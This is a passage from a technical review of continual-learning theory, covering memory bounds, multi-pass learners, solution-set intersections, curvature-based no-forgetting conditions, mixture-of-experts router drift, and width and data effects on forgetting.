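In this construction, every example from the old tasks has the label "yes" and every example from the last task has the label "no". A system that knew which task an example came from would need only one bit per task. The difficulty is entirely in recognising the task, which fits Kim and colleagues' theorem that no class-incremental system can do well without recognising it. More generally, a system that knows the task can store a separate function for each one, at about db bits each. The total is about kdb bits,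 which is smaller than kdb/ε by a factor of at least 100. One frozen module per task can therefore get below the limit, but only if something outside the system supplies the task's identity.

### Seeing the tasks again

A learner that can go through the whole sequence c times needs far less memory. Chen and colleagues give a method that works for any class and any ε up to 0.1, and needs about

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} db$$

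bits, up to logarithmic factors and powers of c. With 100 tasks and an allowed error of 0.1, k/ε is 1,000:

| Passes | Memory, in units of db |
|---|---|
| 1 (storing examples) | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 3.2 |

In each pass, the learner trains one new function on a small sample drawn from all the tasks, with extra weight on examples that its earlier functions got wrong. The final answer is a majority vote. The learner also has to store the function from every pass, which adds c units. In this example, six passes need about 16 units in total and twelve need about 15, so further passes soon stop helping.

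The vote is essential because a majority of several functions need not belong to the original class. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to that class can reduce memory only by a factor of about c³ with c passes. If k/ε were a billion, the voting learner would need about 44 units of memory with twelve passes, including its stored functions, while the restricted learner could still need more than half a million.

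A pass here means fresh access to every old task. The theorem does not imply that a small replay buffer is enough, because a buffer counts as memory. The theorem is useful when old tasks come back by themselves, as they do for a robot that returns to similar places, or when the learner's owner keeps the old data in cheap storage elsewhere. If the law requires the owner to delete the data, the one-pass limit applies.

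### Remembering every solution

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner must retain if it cannot predict the next task. Let S₁ be the set of all weight settings that solve the first task well enough, S₂ the set for the second, and so on. After t tasks, a learner that has forgotten nothing must have weights

$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

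In the two-weight model, suppose task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B an output of 0 for (1, 0). Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 solves A, and every point with w₁ = 0 solves B, so only (0, 2) solves both. A learner that remembers only the weights it found for A, (1, 1), cannot determine that (0, 2) also solves A. Any point on the line could be the only one that also solves the next task, so the learner has to remember the whole line.

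Knoblauch and colleagues say a learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group of interchangeable solutions that the tasks so far have not ruled out. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on which tasks can occur, every optimal learner has perfect memory. In their view, this explains why replay tends to beat weight penalties. Stored examples approximate the old solution sets, while a penalty assumes something about their shape. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, assumes that each weight matters separately.

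Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no known algorithm could do it quickly for every large problem. An optimal learner has to find a point that two solution sets share, which is at least as hard as deciding whether they share one. The paper cites results showing that this decision is hard for certain families of shapes. But its own illustration, a linear model that must keep every prediction close to its target, is not a hard case, because its solution sets are defined by linear inequalities and linear programming can efficiently find a point that satisfies them all. The hardness must come from more complicated solution sets.

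Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, avoid the problem by assuming that at least one weight setting solves every task. Their learner solves each new task using only settings that also solve the old ones:

$$K_t = \underset{w \in K_{t-1}}{\arg\min}\; L_t(w)$$

It never forgets, and it ends with the same set of solutions as joint training on all tasks. Nobody can yet build it for neural networks, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, but it is practical for linear regression. The learner stores one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can still move without affecting old tasks. After task A, it stores the solution (1, 1) and the direction (1, −1). Training on B then moves the weights along that direction to (0, 2), the same result as with the full Fisher matrix.

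The list of free directions never grows as tasks arrive, but it can be very large from the start. A model with a million weights could have almost a million free directions, each a million numbers long, which would take about as much memory as the full Fisher matrix. Storing the directions already in use takes less memory at first, but that list grows with each task.

### When protected weights guarantee no forgetting

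Lanzillotta and colleagues reach a similar condition for neural networks by extending the curvature formula described earlier to a series of tasks. They again assume that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the solutions lie close together. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the curvature matrices of the old tasks, and Δ is the change in the weights during task t, the network forgets nothing exactly when

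$$\Delta_t^{\top}\left(H_1 + \dots + H_{t-1}\right)\Delta_t = 0$$

At a minimum, a loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so the summed curvature along a direction can be zero only if every old task's loss is flat along it. The number of independent directions in which the summed curvature is not zero roughly measures the capacity that old tasks have used.

One method that meets the condition is gradient projection memory. It records the signals that old examples send into each layer and allows only weight changes that leave the layer's response to those signals unchanged. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks this prevents forgetting even far from the old solutions, provided that the curvature does not link weights in different layers. More directly, if the first layer responds to an old example as before, the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to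 the output. Practical versions record only the strongest directions in these signals, so the guarantee is approximate.

For PackNet and progressive networks, the paper offers only an informal argument that new tasks change weights the old tasks do not use. Freezing already keeps the outputs on old tasks identical, so these methods need no approximation. But preventing forgetting does not guarantee plasticity. Suppose PackNet solves task A with the first weight alone, at (2, 0), and freezes that weight. On B's input, (1, 0), the frozen weight produces 2 and the free weight has no effect, so the network can never learn B, although (0, 2) would have solved both tasks.

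The assumption that solutions lie close together often fails in practice. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a small network on five tasks of rotated digits and used the curvature of the loss to predict how much the loss on old tasks would rise. With a very small learning rate, the rise averaged 0.30 and the prediction was off by 0.15. With a more ordinary rate, the rise averaged 2.26 and the prediction was off by 1.55. At the higher rate, two methods that rely on curvature near the old solution forgot about as much as plain training, while gradient projection memory still forgot little.

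The condition also helped in larger networks when the learning rate was low. On Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, protecting only the 20 steepest directions of each task cut average forgetting in a ResNet-18 from 29 to 16 points, though results varied a lot between runs.

### Experts and their router

Guarantees about frozen weights don't cover the router, which can fail on its own. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with N linear tasks. In each round, one task arrives at random with fewer examples than the model has weights, so many weight settings fit the examples perfectly. The router sends the task to one of M experts, whose weights move to the nearest setting that fits.

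A single expert never settles. After many rounds its average error approaches

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n \neq n'} \left\|w_n - w_{n'}\right\|^2$$

where w_n is the correct setting for task n. With two tasks, this is half the squared distance between their solutions.

With several experts, the router trains to balance the load and to prefer experts that barely need to change. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each expert specialises in one task after an exploration period T₁ of about M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. This requires more experts than tasks, on the order of N ln N. From then on, the expected forgetting is

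$$F_t = \frac{T_1 - 1}{t - 1}\, F_{T_1}$$

All the forgetting happens during exploration, so average forgetting falls as the number of rounds grows. If exploration ends at round 101, average forgetting at round 1,001 is a tenth of what it was at round 101. When there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert takes a cluster of similar tasks, and forgetting settles at a small constant that depends on how much the tasks within a cluster differ. Extra experts only prolong exploration, so twenty experts need four times as many rounds as five and end up no better.

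These results hold only if the router stops learning. In the model, a small number σ₀ sets how much the tasks differ. If the router keeps training, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong experts first grows to about σ₀^0.75, then shrinks to about σ₀^1.75. The router also adds random noise of about σ₀^1.25 to its scores to spread the load across experts. For σ₀ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the gap falls from ten times the noise to a tenth of it, so the router starts to choose almost at random. In simulations with six linear tasks, errors fell nearly to zero when the router stopped learning in time but swung widely when it did not. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

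Router drift also appears in a large trained model. *SAME* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts system for models that handle images and text, froze the experts and the first task's features and let only the router keep learning. Accuracy on the first task fell by up to 2.1%. Chu and colleagues avoided this drift by freezing NESTOR's routers while the model trained on new text. *SAME* instead restricts the directions in which its router can change.

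A frozen router cannot learn to recognise a new kind of task, a drawback that the theorem does not reflect. This does no harm in Li and colleagues' model, because the tasks come from a fixed pool and keep returning. Each task's data also contains a distinctive signal that the router can detect. Both conditions make the problem much easier than the one for which the memory limit was proved.

### Width, data and the number of tasks

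Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, studied a network without any protection against forgetting. It has one hidden layer of m units, which square their inputs, and only that layer trains. In each task, inputs with D features cluster around four points. Opposite points share a label, so no straight line separates the two classes. The points of different tasks lie at right angles to one another. Each task has n examples and T training steps of size η. After k tasks, the training loss on task j has risen by at most about

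$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{k-j}}{D\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\eta T\sqrt{k-j}}{D^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(D)} + \frac{\eta^2T^2k^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where polylog(D) is a power of the logarithm of D.

The term containing n falls by half when later tasks have four times as many examples. Tasks at right angles interfere only through chance patterns in their data, which average out in larger samples, so more data on new tasks protects performance on old ones. The term containing m also halves when the network is four times as wide, but quadruples when the number of tasks doubles. Neither more data nor more width shrinks the middle term, and longer training raises all three.

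Taheri and colleagues prove that forgetting vanishes as the number of features D grows, if each of the k tasks has about D²k examples and the network has about D⁸k⁴ hidden units. With ten features and four tasks, that is 400 examples per task and roughly 26 billion hidden units. In their experiments, the benefits of width appeared at only 100 to 10,000 units, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size. In a test with digits, where the first task had just 50 images, enlarging the second task's dataset generally reduced forgetting of the first.

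The paper also covers a penalty that pulls every weight back equally. In the limit of a very wide network, the gradient stays constant during a task, and a penalty of strength λ has the same effect as multiplying the step size by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}{\eta\lambda T}$$

With ηλ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the network learns as if it had trained for 10 steps instead of 100. The penalty reduces forgetting only by reducing learning. The result does not extend to penalties that rate the importance of each weight, such as elastic weight consolidation, and the analysis applies only to the lazy regime.

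### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Ordinary data can require far less memory than the worst case. For Split MNIST, with five tasks and 6,272 bits per image, kdb/ε comes to about 390 gigabytes if the network has a million weights, d equals the number of weights and the allowed error is 0.01. The entire MNIST training set takes up about 47 megabytes, so a learner could store all of it and retrain. The tasks in the proof are random choices with no pattern to learn, whereas images of the same digit have a great deal in common. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case limits do not always predict practical difficulty, and note that gradient descent copes well with many problems that learning theory had classed as intractable.

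The positive results, by contrast, are limited because they rely on conditions that make forgetting easier to avoid, such as a solution shared across tasks, recurring tasks or orthogonal tasks. The teacher-student analysis of task similarity does cover networks that learn new features, but only very small ones.

Most of these theorems also treat forgetting as purely harmful. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured forgetting in trained deep networks and found that a moderate amount made learning more efficient, even when the data did not change over time. A network that can only approximate what it has seen must discard some information to make room for more, so it may not need a guarantee of zero forgetting to learn well.
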